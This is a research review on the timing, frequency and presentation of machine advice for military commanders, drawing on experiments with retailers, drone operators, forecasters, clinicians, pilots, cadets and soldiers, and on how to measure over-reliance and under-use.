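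Pairs took 11.20 seconds to capture a target with correct labels, 13.24 with no labels and 16.97 with swapped ones. They were significantly slower with swapped labels than with correct labels or none, but the advantage of correct labels over none could have been due to chance. Similarly, a decision aid that marks its forecasts "90% certain" at a pause could do more damage than one that shows no figure, if those forecasts are usually wrong.

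Half of the pairs could also see each other's information. These pairs were not significantly slower than the others, but they gave lower ratings for their awareness of the situation (3.04 out of 4 against 3.32) and their trust in their partners (3.42 against 3.76). The researchers suggest that students who could see their partner's information second-guessed the partner's decisions. In some of these pairs, the student moving the units sometimes acted well before the other had marked the target and sometimes well after. The rounds with the most uneven timing also had the slowest captures.

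The students rated their own awareness, so extra information may have lowered their confidence without reducing what they knew. Lower confidence could even be an improvement for commanders as overconfident as those in MDC2. This experiment changed who saw the information, not how often it arrived, so it is not evidence about the best update interval.

### Chasing yesterday's demand

*Is timely information always better?* (Lurie and Swaminathan, 2009) reports four inventory experiments, mainly about noise. People made worse decisions with more frequent feedback when demand was noisy. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Downside of Real-Time Data* describes the first experiment, in which 76 students played retailers selling a product that could not be kept for the next period. The students had to order stock before they knew the demand, which varied randomly within a fixed range.

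In each 30-day game, some students placed an order and saw the results every day, others every three days and others every six. All of them eventually saw the same daily sales figures, but those who saw them daily earned the least, especially when demand varied widely. They seemed to give the previous day's sales too much weight.

An invented example shows why reacting to each day's demand is costly. Suppose a retailer's daily demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 units, and a leftover unit costs as much as a missed sale. The best order is 50 units every day, which misses demand by 25 units on average. Ordering yesterday's demand misses by 33 units on average, while ordering the average of the past six days misses by only about 26. Students who received six days' figures at once could more easily see that the highs and lows canceled out.

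*Real-time Business Data Can Hurt Decision-making*, a 2006 Georgia Tech news release on an earlier version of the research, reports the two researchers' advice that managers who get frequent feedback temper their reactions to the newest data. A commander could do this by comparing RAID's new forecast with the previous one before moving the reserve.

However, the inventory game leaves out the main reason for frequent updates. Students could not use one day's demand to predict the next day's, so less frequent updates never left them with an outdated plan. In terms of the model above, the game has an r of zero, and the best interval is as long as possible. Enemy movements are more predictable. A Red team halfway to the police station will probably still be heading there a minute later, so the newest report deserves more weight than the newest sales figure.

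The students who received feedback more often also placed orders more often, and either could have hurt their performance. RAID's pauses also combined the two, since each update came with a chance to change the plan. An experiment could separate them by giving all commanders an update every 5 minutes but letting half of them change the plan only every 15 minutes.

Cary Deck found that rapid feedback helped players with a similar inventory problem. According to Culverhouse College of Business' *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right*, the players saw new results every few seconds and could adjust their orders at any point. Over hundreds of results, their orders moved closer to the best amount. According to Deck, one lucky result can make a bad strategy look good in slower experiments, but luck evens out over hundreds of results.

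Lurie and Swaminathan's students all saw the same 30 days of sales per game, while Deck's players saw many more results than players in earlier experiments. Deck's finding is therefore as much about how many results players saw as about how quickly they saw them. A two-hour battle with seven scheduled updates gives commanders far too little experience for luck to even out, but they could get enough beforehand by playing hundreds of short simulated fights with the decision aid.

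Studies of feedback on people's own work also suggest that the best frequency can be fairly low. Casas-Arce, Lourenço and Martínez-Jerez (2016) varied the feedback given to 800 professionals at an insurance repair company. Those who got detailed feedback once a month did best, and those who got it weekly did no better than a control group with monthly summaries. In *The impact of feedback frequency on learning and task performance*, Lam, DeRue and colleagues (2011) found that performance rose with the frequency of feedback up to a point, then fell as people put in less effort. Both results are consistent with an intermediate frequency being best. But this feedback was about how well people were working, whereas a commander at a pause needs to know what the enemy is doing.

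### A new plan every 30 seconds

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran experiments much closer to RAID's, because a machine recommended plans and a person decided whether to use them. One operator supervised several unmanned vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. The software prompted the operator to look at any new plan that it rated better than the current one. The operator could accept, reject or change the new plan while the mission continued.

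Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, found that rapid replanning could overload operators and worsen the whole system's performance. They prompted operators to replan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, but operators could also replan whenever they liked. Those who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly increased their workload and limited the vehicles' performance.

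A follow-up, *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), started 29 operators at the same three intervals but let them choose another with a dial or turn the prompts off. Each operator played three 15-minute sessions, one from each starting interval. Operators found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time when they started at 30 seconds. They destroyed more hostile targets when they started at 45 seconds than at either of the other intervals. The starting interval made no significant difference to how much of the area they searched.

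Operators changed the interval in 54 of the 87 sessions. Those who started at 30 or 45 seconds tended to lengthen it, and those who started at 120 tended to shorten it. The starting interval still influenced the final setting, which averaged 71, 81 and 94 seconds for operators who started at 30, 45 and 120 seconds, respectively, excluding those who ended with the prompts off. A designer's default could therefore influence how often commanders see advice, even if they can change it.

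The cause of the poor results at 30 seconds is unclear. On average, operators opened the new plans about equally often whatever the starting interval, so time spent comparing plans probably doesn't explain the difference. The prompts, a green light and a sound, may have distracted operators even when they didn't respond. But if frequent prompts were harmful in themselves, operators who kept them frequent should have done worse, and Clare and colleagues found no such correlation. They used a different scenario for each session and do not say whether each starting interval was always paired with the same scenario. If it was, a slightly harder scenario could have produced the poor results at 30 seconds.

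The best interval also depends on the goal. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Maere and Clare, 2010) reports that with more replanning, the system destroyed more targets but tracked them less well. Frequent updates might similarly help a RAID commander's Blue force catch exposed Red teams but make it harder to keep the four buildings covered.

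Experiments with 30-second intervals are relevant to a battle with updates every 15 minutes because what matters is the share of each interval that the operator spends on the advice. An operator who needs 10 seconds to judge a plan every 30 seconds spends a third of the mission judging plans. So does a commander who needs 5 minutes for an update every 15 minutes, if the battle keeps running. These experiments therefore apply more to running battles than to paused ones.

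### Radar updates every minute

Weather forecasters have benefited from faster updates. In *Forecaster Performance and Workload* (Wilson, Heinselman and colleagues, 2017), 30 US National Weather Service forecasters worked through nine recorded weather events as if they were live. Radar images arrived about every one, two or five minutes, and each forecaster worked at all three speeds.

| Radar update interval | Median warning time before severe weather | Tornadoes with a warning | Tornado warnings that were false alarms |
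|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 17 minutes | 78% | 29% |
| 2 minutes | 14.5 minutes | 74% | 45% |
| 5 minutes | 13.6 minutes | 62% | 44% |

The differences in warning time were not statistically significant overall (p = 0.17). They were significant for the first severe weather in each event, with medians of 14.5, 10.5 and 5.5 minutes, but only after the researchers left out two events in which update speed had made little difference. Choosing events by their results makes the effect look stronger than it was. Still, faster updates also gave more warning in an earlier experiment in the same program, with a median of 21.5 minutes for one-minute updates and 17.3 for five-minute updates.

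Forecasters did not generally overreact when data arrived more often. In one harmless storm, 3 of the 10 forecasters with one-minute updates issued a needless warning, compared with 7 of the 10 with five-minute updates. In another harmless storm, nearly all the forecasters did so, regardless of the interval. The program's first experiment had found more needless warnings with faster updates, but it involved only 12 forecasters. In the 2017 study, faster updates increased the forecasters' workload, but on average they rated it between "relaxed" and "comfortable".

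Forecasters have two advantages over Lurie and Swaminathan's students. A storm develops continuously, so a new radar image shows where it is heading, and experienced forecasters have learned which changes matter. A commander who watches Red teams move can also see where they are heading, and may have learned which changes matter. But unlike a forecaster, the commander can be misled by feints and has to direct platoons while watching.

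The forecasters received fresh observations, while the drone operators received new plans. Unlike an observation, which only adds to what a person knows, a new plan also requires a decision. A decision aid could therefore refresh Red's positions every minute and recommend moves much less often.

### Work on AI advice since 2025

Researchers have recently returned to the timing of machine advice, mainly using simulations. *When not to help* (2025) assumes that users become less engaged when an AI system advises them too often. In its simulations, a system that adapted its timing to the user generally did better than simpler strategies. Its advantage shrank when users could handle unfamiliar situations on their own, and the penalty for frequent advice faded sooner when users regained their engagement quickly. Because the study assumes the drop in engagement, it cannot show how strongly real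 commanders would react to frequent advice.

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) models an AI system that learns from a group of people in a changing world. If each update uses resources, not every change justifies one. These updates are to the AI's own knowledge, but the same reasoning applies to updates that take up a commander's attention. One Red team crossing the street may not justify a new recommendation, while four teams leaving the market together probably would.

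*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment with live participants that did not vary how often they received advice. Participants made their own judgment, then saw an AI recommendation without knowing how reliable it was. They tended to stay close to their original judgment, and this tendency depended on how confident they were and whether the recommendation agreed with them.

Such caution could be a reason for more frequent updates. Suppose a commander puts the chance of an attack on the clinic at 10%, the decision aid keeps estimating 70%, and each update moves the commander a third of the remaining distance. The commander's estimate rises to 30%, then 43%, then 52%. The commander considers an attack more likely than not only after the third update, which comes 30 minutes after the first if updates arrive every 15 minutes, and 10 minutes after it if they arrive every 5.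 But if the updates repeat the same evidence, the second and third should not change the commander's estimate, and repetition would make a wrong forecast just as convincing as a correct one.

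## Experiments on when advice appears and who asks for it

A commander who has already decided to send the reserve north will read a recommendation to send it south differently from one who has no plan yet. The designers of a decision aid therefore have to choose at what point in the commander's thinking to show its advice. Researchers have compared several ways of doing this, mostly with online workers, clinicians and pilots rather than soldiers.

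### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What the commander sees | Expected effort | Expected effect on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice at once | The recommendation, from the first look at the screen | Low | More over-reliance, because accepting is easier than checking |
| Decision first | The recommendation, but only after entering a plan | High, because the commander plans without help | Less over-reliance but more under-use, because people tend to stick to a plan they have made |
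| Advice on request | Nothing until the commander clicks | Up to the commander | Less over-reliance if the commander asks with a question in mind, but under-use if the commander never asks |
| Continuous support | Important facts, marked throughout the battle, with no recommendation | Moderate, and spread over time | No recommendation to follow blindly, but the marks can still steer attention |

Deciding first also makes it easier to see which decisions are doubtful. Suppose the reserve can go north or south. The commander alone picks the better direction 70% of the time and the software 75%, and their errors are unrelated. If the commander decides first, the two will agree 60% of the time, and when they agree, the chance that they are right is

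0.7 × 0.75 / (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25) = 0.875.

When the commander and the software disagree, the software is right only 56% of the time. A commander who sees the advice before forming a judgment and adopts it will be right 75% of the time, but can't use disagreements to identify which decisions need checking.

### Making people think before they accept advice

Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgments, a technique known as cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They argue that people form a general view of how good the AI is and follow or ignore its recommendations accordingly, rarely weighing each one.

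The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from about ten options, then chose a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and a short explanation immediately. Others had to either click to see the advice, answer before seeing it and then revise, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear. A comparison group had no AI.

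| Participants who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| When the AI was right (calculated from the other rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, participants followed its advice 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time if they had a forcing design. On the full decision, which included the substitute, they followed it 30% and 26% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Even with a forcing design, participants did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI.

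The forcing designs did not improve accuracy overall, and the table suggests why. They raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong but lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. If both effects are real, they cancel out when the AI is wrong about one time in five. With an AI that is wrong one time in ten, a forcing design would lower accuracy by 2 or 3 points, assuming people behaved the same way with the better AI.

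Results did not differ significantly whether advice appeared on request, after the person's first answer, or after a wait, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer advice on request to the other two. Commanders using RAID had a similar wait in 2005, when an update took two minutes on average.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. In general, when the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues measured how much each participant enjoyed demanding mental work. Among those who enjoyed it more, forcing cut over-reliance on the ingredient question from 77% to 57%, but these participants also trusted and liked the forcing designs less. Among the rest, over-reliance fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that was not statistically significant. A commander who finds such a design annoying might turn it off, even if it helps.

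Participants chose ingredients online with no serious consequences, so they may have had little reason to think hard. Commanders have more at stake but less time.

### Later tests of the idea

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether people learn from advice. Participants judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. Those who answered first and then saw a recommendation with an explanation made better decisions, but did no better than unaided participants on later questions about the same facts. Those who saw only the explanation, such as a note that avocados are high in fat, made better decisions and also learned. The AI was always right, so the experiments could not measure over-reliance. But the results suggest that a commander might learn more from a fact such as "Three Red teams have left the market" than from a recommendation such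 as "Send the reserve south."

*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025) describes a more recent experiment that tried a decision-first design with a language model. Participants invested in a choice of funds. One assistant recommended funds directly. The other asked participants to write down their own plan and reasons, then commented on them. With the second assistant, participants had slightly better diversified portfolios and made fewer trades. They were evenly split on which assistant they preferred, and found that the direct recommendations gave them more new ideas. A commander stuck on a familiar enemy pattern may need new ideas more than comments on the existing plan.

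*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies cognitive forcing to AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance or trust. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which delaying advice made people less likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Forcing may therefore make people more reluctant to take advice rather than better at judging it.

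### The first idea tends to stick

Time pressure makes it harder for people to move away from the first answer they consider. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two experiments that support this. Rastogi and colleagues showed participants an AI prediction at the start of each task, and those with less time stayed closer to wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues showed the advice after participants had made a first decision, and those with less time were less likely to abandon that decision. Hurried commanders may therefore rely too much on advice they see before making a decision and too little on advice they see afterward.

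Swaroop and colleagues studied the same problem with logic puzzles in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023). Under time pressure, participants who saw advice before deciding answered faster than those who saw it afterwards, and were about as accurate. This result favors showing good advice immediately in a running battle, where delay can kill people.

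### Clinicians who answered before the advice appeared

All three of these experiments used laypeople, but Mastrianni and colleagues tested 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians trained in emergency care. Each clinician worked through 12 cases, many of them borderline, based on real injured children, and decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed brain surgery. A recorded voice described the case for about 90 seconds, and the clinician then had 30 seconds to answer.

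Three cases had no AI, and three had a display that collected the findings as the voice reported them. In the other six, the display also showed a recommendation on each treatment after the recording ended. A quarter of these recommendations were deliberately wrong.

| | Correct recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 306 | 102 |
| Clinician had answered and moved on before it appeared | 103 | 31 |
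| Clinician saw it while holding the opposite answer | 66 | 31 |
| Clinician then switched to match it | 15 | 2 |

In about a third of these decisions, the clinician never saw the recommendation. In more than four-fifths, the clinician had at least picked an answer before the recommendation appeared, often before hearing the physical examination results.

Clinicians who had already answered rarely changed their minds. They changed 15 of 66 wrong answers after correct advice, and 2 of 31 right answers after wrong advice. The main problem was that they used the advice too little, though they may also have been somewhat more likely to accept good advice than bad. The numbers are too small to be sure, especially since each clinician made several of the decisions.

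Clinicians were still more likely to be right with recommendations than with no AI. The odds of a correct answer were 1.8 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). Showing the findings alone made no significant difference.

However, the recommendations probably don't explain the whole improvement. The two displays worked the same way while the recording was playing, but 64% of the final answers that clinicians chose during that time were right in the cases with recommendations, compared with 55% in those with only the display of findings. Some of this gap arises because the early answers exclude wrong ones that clinicians corrected after seeing the recommendation, but there were too few corrections to explain all of it. Mastrianni and colleagues also found no significant difference in accuracy between cases with correct and wrong recommendations, which would be surprising if clinicians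 had relied heavily on the recommendations.

In a paused wargame, the control cell restarts the clock, so a commander cannot move on before the advice arrives. But the commander can settle on a plan before the software finishes computing. In the 2005 games, two minutes looking at a frozen map could have been enough to decide where to send the reserve. Advice that arrives after a pause has begun may therefore unintentionally work like advice in a decision-first design.

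Designers who want the advice to shape the plan could have the software start computing two minutes before the pause, so that the advice is ready when the battle stops. The advice would then be based on information that is two minutes old. Designers who want an independent judgment could ask the commander to record a plan while waiting for the advice. Experimenters could also use that plan to see what the commander would have done without the advice, which the 2005 games did not show.

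In emergency medicine, too, early advice rests on less information, but late advice may come after the team has begun preparing a transfusion. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that software could estimate how likely a missing test result is to change the recommendation and how long the result will take. For a commander, similar software could estimate whether it is worth waiting for a drone to reach the market before moving the reserve.

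### Pilots who planned before the emergency

Continuous support can avoid this timing problem because it starts before there is a decision to make. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested it with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. Each pilot had to choose another airport after an engine failure, after a passenger's heart attack and after the destination airport closed.

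All the pilots had a table of nearby airports, with details such as weather and remaining fuel. One group of eight pilots had only this table, which they could open once the emergency began. A second group also got up to three recommended airports at that point. A third group had continuous support, meaning the table was available throughout the flight and marked possible problems in yellow or red. The fourth group had continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

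The airport closure tested over-reliance. The flight was heading for Hamburg, and the software's first recommendation was nearby Hanover, which did not take into account the other Hamburg flights that would also divert there. Six of the eight pilots with only recommendations chose Hanover without considering this traffic. So did four of the pilots with only continuous support, three of those with both, and one of those with only the table.

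Recommendations alone led to significantly more of these mistakes than the plain table. The study does not show that continuous support is safer than recommendations, because a gap of six against four or larger would occur by chance about 30% of the time with groups this small.

Continuous support also influenced pilots without recommending anything, by marking Berlin's slightly wet runway in red. Many pilots judged the runway safe but found the color hard to ignore, and one said it had made Hanover look better. If a decision aid shaded the street to the police station red because of an old report of gunfire, a commander might similarly avoid the street even after judging the report unimportant.

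In the heart attack scenario, pilots with both kinds of support decided about 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though the evidence for this difference was weak (p = 0.073). Many pilots with both had already chosen Casablanca for an urgent landing, and the recommendation confirmed their choice. Pilots who had only the recommendation had to check it from scratch.

This preparation helped less in the other two scenarios. Pilots spent several minutes dealing with the failed engine, and by then the aircraft had flown on and their plans were outdated. When Hamburg closed, they had plenty of time and needed an airport that would suit the passengers and the airline, but they had mostly prepared for emergencies that required a quick landing.

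A commander with continuous support could likewise enter a pause with a plan for responding to an attack on the police station, and need only a moment to confirm it. The plan would be less useful if the attack came at the waterworks. Continuous support also requires attention between pauses. The pilots could study the table during quiet flight, but RAID's commanders gave orders almost nonstop.

Seventeen of the 32 pilots liked having recommendations or wanted them added, and eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. All the pilots accepted the marks, although some disagreed with particular ones. Thirty said the main benefit was having so much information in one place, which even the plain table provided.

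Zhang and Reicherts suggest that the best time to offer support is when a person has a rough idea and is still weighing its pros and cons. Before then, advice can anchor the person's thinking, and afterward the person may already have settled on a plan. In a wargame, that moment would come at a different time in each pause, so advice given on a fixed schedule could easily miss it.

### Over-reliance across fifty tasks

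People may also check advice less carefully the longer they use it. For *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023), Zhang, Tong and colleagues asked 47 people to read 50 short biographies and pick each person's occupation from a list of five. An AI suggested an answer for each biography, and exactly one suggestion in every block of five was wrong.

Some participants did all 50 tasks in one session. Their over-reliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, from roughly 47% in the first block to 60% in the last, according to a line fitted to the data. The time they spent on each task fell by more than half.

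Other participants did one block at a time, with at least an hour between blocks. Their over-reliance also grew if the AI explained its suggestions, but fell slightly if it didn't. Zhang and Reicherts later wrote that over-reliance grew even when people used the AI in short, spread-out sessions, but the 2023 data support this only when the AI explained its suggestions.

Fatigue could explain the growth, or participants could have come to trust an AI that was usually right. Spreading out the tasks was meant to separate these explanations, but participants found the repeated sessions annoying too. The distinction matters for commanders because rest would not correct misplaced trust.

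With seven scheduled updates per battle, a commander would receive 50 updates over about seven battles. This kind of over-reliance might hardly show in one wargame but become a problem over a long exercise. However, a commander who can see Red's positions at the next pause has a regular chance to catch the software's mistakes. Experimenters could measure how reliance changes by planting one wrong forecast in each battle of a series and recording how often commanders follow it.

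### Free to request any information

People who can choose what information they see do not necessarily choose well. In Nadav-Greenberg and Joslyn (2009), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Everyone saw the expected overnight temperature. One group saw nothing else. Other groups also saw either the lower end of a range that had an 80% chance of containing the actual temperature, both ends of that range, or the probability of freezing. A final group could request any or all of this extra information.

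The final group did worse than participants who automatically received one kind of extra information. Most people in the final group requested several kinds, although many asked for fewer as they learned which were useful.

The information a forecast gives can affect the decision. Suppose salting costs a town $1,000 and an unsalted freeze costs it $6,000, so the town should salt if the chance of freezing is above one in six. One night the forecast is 36°F, and the lower end of the range is 30°F. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, the chance of a temperature below 32°F is about 20%, so the town should salt. Someone who sees "20%" can decide immediately, while someone who sees the range has to work out the probability and may be tempted to skip salting because 36°F is above freezing.

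Unlike the others, the final group had to choose, and it usually saw more information, so either difference could have caused its poorer decisions. The participants also requested facts about a fixed forecast, while RAID's commanders requested a new estimate of a changing battle. The result is more relevant to software that offers a menu of possible enemy futures, assumptions and animations than to RAID. A commander might spend a short lull looking through the menu when one figure for the chance of an attack on the clinic would have been enough.

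### When the commander doesn't know to ask

Relying on commanders to request advice also fails when they don't know that the situation has changed, which is a particular risk if they are as overconfident as the commanders in MDC2. Even commanders who ask every 5 to 15 minutes, the usual rate in RAID, may not ask at the right moment.

Suppose commanders notice 60% of important changes and request an update one minute after each. They don't notice the other 40% until the attack begins. Adding a scheduled update every 15 minutes would reveal those changes after 7.5 minutes on average, if the software detects them. The average delay over all changes would then be

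0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 7.5 = 3.6 minutes.

Scheduled updates therefore alert commanders to changes they might miss, and giving other advice only on request saves time. But an attack that develops in five minutes could still be over before the next scheduled update.

Alerts can close that gap because the software monitors the battle continuously and notifies the commander when something important changes. At Fort Dix, LG-RAID's warnings appeared automatically on a handheld device, but the leader had to tap a warning to request the recommended response. The leader could therefore think before seeing the recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people can resist unsolicited advice when it contradicts their first idea.

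The downside of alerts depends on how often they are false. For example, software might check for important changes every minute of a two-hour battle in which six of the 120 minutes bring one. If it catches 90% of the changes and raises a false alert in 5% of the other minutes, the commander will get about 5.4 real alerts and 5.7 false ones. A stricter setting might catch 60% of the changes and raise a false alert in only 1% of the other minutes. The commander would then get 3.6 real alerts and about one false one, but would miss 2.4 changes instead of 0.6.

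False alerts interrupt commanders and can make them less likely to use the next real alert. When the system misses a change, the lack of an alert is misleading, as it was when RAID missed most of Red's feints.

The lack of an alert is better evidence that nothing is there if the software rarely misses anything. Zhang and colleagues describe a tool, designed by Lindvall and colleagues, that directs pathologists to parts of a tissue image that might contain a tumor. The designers set it to catch as many tumors as possible, even if that meant more false leads. A pathologist who finds no tumor in the marked areas can therefore be fairly confident that the rest of the image has none. This approach suits images that don't change and take little time to check. It would be less practical for a commander who had to send a drone to check every false lead, because the supply of drones would soon run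 out.

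## Over-reliance and under-use among military users

Soldiers may treat machine advice differently from the online workers, clinicians and pilots in the experiments on timing. They train to act fast and follow procedure, and they know that a mistake can kill people. Researchers have begun to test cadets and serving soldiers, and two air-defense disasters show the harm that over-reliance and under-use can each cause. To compare reliance across these cases, we need to measure more than how often people agree with the machine.

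### Two commanders who agree with the machine equally often

An experimenter can measure reliance by recording a commander's first decision, the machine's advice and the commander's final decision. Each can be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. The table follows one in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, but uses simpler labels.

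| First decision | Advice | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The commander resisted bad advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-use |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The commander accepted a correction |
| Right | Right | Right | The advice confirmed a good decision |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The advice confirmed a mistake |
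| Right | Right | Wrong | The commander dropped a good decision that the machine shared |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The commander caught a mistake that the machine shared |

People almost always keep their first decision when the machine agrees with it, so the first four rows reveal the most. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, use only those rows for their two measures:

share of wrong advice adopted = wrong advice adopted / wrong advice that contradicted the first decision

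share of right advice rejected = right advice rejected / right advice that contradicted the first decision.

Suppose two commanders each decide 100 times whether to send the reserve north or south, and only one direction is right each time. Each commander's initial choices match the machine's advice in 60 cases, and 50 of those shared answers are right. In the other 40 cases, the machine and the commander are each right 20 times. Each commander then switches to the machine's answer in 20 of those 40 cases.

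| | Commander A | Commander B |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that match the machine | 80 | 80 |
| Right advice adopted, out of 20 | 18 | 10 |
| Wrong advice adopted, out of 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Share of right advice rejected | 10% | 50% |
| Share of wrong advice adopted | 10% | 50% |
| Final decisions that are right | 86 | 70 |

Each commander alone would have been right 70 times, and so would the machine alone. With the machine, Commander A makes 16 more right decisions by telling good advice from bad. Commander B makes no more, and would have done as well by tossing a coin at each disagreement. An experimenter who recorded only how often they agreed with the machine, or how often they switched, would find no difference between them.

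The measured rate of over-reliance also depends on the choice of denominator. Ten of the 22 experiments in the review judged reliance from final decisions, regardless of the person's first answer. By that method, Commander A "adopted" wrong advice in 12 of 30 cases, or 40%, because the count includes the 10 mistakes the commander had already made alone. The same commander can therefore score 10% in one study and 40% in another.

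No one can calculate how often RAID's commanders over-relied on its advice or under-used it, because Ownby and Kott did not record what the commanders would have done before showing them the advice.

### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports one of the few experiments that recorded all three steps with a military group. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point decided whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

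Participants learned to identify the aircraft by wing taper, wing tip and tail shape, and practiced on five pictures with feedback. They then judged ten more pictures, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. Some features were partly or fully hidden. After most answers, they saw a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the recommendation was right. They also described the algorithm or analyst as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing.

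The main results come from the five easier pictures, in which participants could check the advice against the visible features.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, in an analysis of wrong advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Recorded as rejecting right AI advice, as a share of trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

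The first row understates how often people adopted wrong advice, because its trial counts seem to include trials in which the advice was right. Each cadet judged five easier pictures and got AI advice on about 44% of them, which comes to 519 trials, close to the paper's 516. If half of that advice was wrong, the cadets made 20 errors in about 258 trials (8%), and the public made 143 in about 796 (18%). These rates are close to those in the second row, which also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

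The third row is harder to interpret. If cadets got right advice in about 258 trials, they were recorded as rejecting it in 229, or 89%. But they identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so in most of those trials they had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The paper counts people as following advice only if they switched to it, so it seems to have recorded many who agreed with right advice as rejecting it. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups discounted right advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice, but the figures don't establish that or show whether cadets under-use advice as much as the public does.

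Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. The paper also gives a higher overall switching rate for cadets, 14%, so the difference between the two rates is more informative than their levels. Kahn and colleagues take this difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In this experiment, though, both kinds of adviser were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing between two answers. The cadets responded sensibly to what the experimenters told them, but they would have done as well to ignore the advice.

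This task was very different from a wargame. The cadets answered a survey for a little course credit, and fewer than half of those invited took part. Each recommendation concerned a new aircraft, whereas a commander gets a series of updates on one battle and can check the last forecast against events. The cadets were not in combat, and wrong answers had no consequences. The design also left out errors of omission, since participants never had the chance to act on something the adviser had missed. In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Michael Horowitz said that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military.

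### A little knowledge of AI

The public sample came from a larger experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know a little about AI to rely on it most, because such people know enough to feel confident but not enough to recognize its limits.

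The results roughly fit. In a model that held other traits constant, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched to the AI's answer 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more, then fell to 16% for those with the most. The estimate for people with the most knowledge and experience is less certain because only 25 people answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

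Switching rates alone can't show which group relied on AI well, as the two commanders illustrate. Horowitz and Kahn also measured how often people chose correctly when either their own answer or the AI's was right, but not both. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of correct choices rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. This is better evidence that knowledge helps, although people who know more about AI may also differ in other ways, such as general problem-solving ability.

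Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice picture wrong switched to the AI's answer more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every picture right. Cadets were much better at the task than the public, which could explain part of their resistance to wrong advice, but they still resisted it more after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. A company commander who has fought many battles in cities might similarly resist a bad recommendation because of that experience rather than any knowledge of the software.

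### Soldiers who trusted people more than software

Serving soldiers in Israel leaned toward distrusting AI recommendations. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments with a replica of an AI system that recommends targets. According to the abstract, quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the 2,015 Israeli military personnel who took part were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Yahli Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that they found no evidence of over-reliance, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

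The comparison shows a preference for human sources, which is different from under-use as defined above. To measure under-use, the experimenters would need to know which strikes should have been approved. A soldier who refuses a strike on a building full of civilians may be judging well, whoever recommended it. If soldiers approve 60% of strikes when officers recommend them and 50% of the same strikes when software does, either rate could be closer to the correct one.

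More detailed information closed the gap between the two sources. This is desirable if the details helped soldiers recognize sound recommendations, but worrying if soldiers approved more strikes just because the screen looked more thorough.

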